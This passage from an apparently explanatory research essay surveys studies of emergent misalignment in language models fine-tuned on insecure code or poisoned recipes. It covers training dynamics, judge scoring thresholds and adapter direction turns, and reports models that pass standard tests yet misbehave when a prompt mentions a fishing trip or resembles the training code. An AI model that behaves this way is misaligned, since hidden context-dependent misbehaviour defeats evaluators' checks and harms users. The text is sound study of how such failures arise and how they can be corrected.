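where s measures how strongly that persona outweighs the usual one. If training raises s steadily from −6 to 6, p rises from 0.2 to 12 percent in the first third of training, to 88 percent in the second third and to 99.8 percent in the last. Most of the visible change happens in the middle, though nothing special happens to s there.

The scoring can exaggerate the jump. In many of these experiments, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and only a coherent answer below 30 counts as misaligned. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the average falls from 90 to 50, only 2 percent of answers count as misaligned, but if it falls another 40 points, to 10, 98 percent do.

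Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the change inside the network could be sudden as well. They produced emergent misalignment in small models, in some cases with a low-rank adapter of rank one, which can change a layer's output along only one direction. Researchers can follow how that direction turns during training. Rao and colleagues describe the test, which compares the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later, using the cosine similarity between

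vₜ₋₅ − vₜ and vₜ₊₅ − vₜ.

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the similarity is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1. Turner and colleagues found a sharp turn and linked it to the onset of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues also found a sharp turn at about step 200 of the first round of training, but it did not coincide with a change in the rate of misaligned answers. In later rounds the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A turn in the adapter therefore does not reliably show that a goal has changed, because the adapter can change direction for other reasons, such as learning the style of the answers.

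Findings also differ on how suddenly behaviour changes during training. Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases misalignment rose smoothly as the training loss fell, roughly with the logarithm of the loss. But misalignment can still rise steeply over time if the loss drops quickly, as it did in some of their runs.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code at successive points in a 40-step run. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the two models were about equally aligned until step 8, when the insecure-code model had learned 93 percent of its task. Its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, models had also learned an average of 93 percent of the task when misalignment began. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model learns to write insecure code by adopting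 a malicious persona, because the persona should appear while the model is learning the task. However, Schreiber and Goldstein dated the onset by statistical significance, so they could have missed a small early decline.

The feature can also change before the behaviour does. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5 percent bad data, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers first appeared at somewhere between 25 and 75 percent bad data. These were separately trained models, so the results don't show the order of events within a single run, but they show that a behavioural test can miss a change inside the network.

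An average over questions can also hide sudden changes. As Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code in their training data, the average rate of misaligned answers to prompts resembling the code rose steadily. But on some individual questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share, and on others it peaked and then declined.

Researchers would have to save the model often during one training run, and take several measurements each time, to tell a sudden change in behaviour from a sudden change in the feature. The log-odds of a fixed bad answer relative to a fixed good one are particularly useful because they have no threshold. In the example with two personas, the log-odds of enacting the malicious one are s.

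| Measurement during training | If only behaviour changes suddenly | If the feature also changes suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misaligned answers | Jumps | Jumps |
| Log-odds of a bad answer against a good one | Change steadily | Jump |
| Strength of the persona feature on fixed prompts | Changes steadily | Jumps |

The feature's direction also needs checking, because its measured strength could fall if the direction has merely turned away from the probe. Steering with the feature would then show whether it still has the same effect. None of the studies above combined all these measurements, so the evidence that behaviour can change abruptly is stronger than the evidence that features do.

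### Correction and corruption

If a goal is a pointer, training might be able to turn it towards good behaviour as easily as towards bad. The GPT-4o figures, 6,000 bad examples and at most 200 good ones, do not establish that correction is easier, because Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of bad examples that would misalign the model. Rao and colleagues found that safe advice produced smaller gradients than risky advice, and took this as a possible sign that the model resisted misalignment. The safe answers were also longer, which could have contributed to the difference.

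Correcting a model is harder than corrupting it in one respect, because bad behavior in some situations is enough for it to count as corrupted, so a correction has to work in all of them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when it mentioned a road trip. A pointer can evidently depend on context, and retraining may redirect it only in the contexts that the new examples cover. This would explain why models trained on thousands of good examples after insecure code could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code.

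Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that realigning misaligned models often restored safety only partly, and that repeated rounds of misalignment and realignment made models less capable.

Models also differ in how easily they are corrupted. Only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned in both of their runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, perhaps partly because they had more alignment to lose. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping fine-tuning early would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. Developers who can test a model during fine-tuning may therefore find it easier to prevent misalignment than to confirm afterwards that they have corrected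 it.
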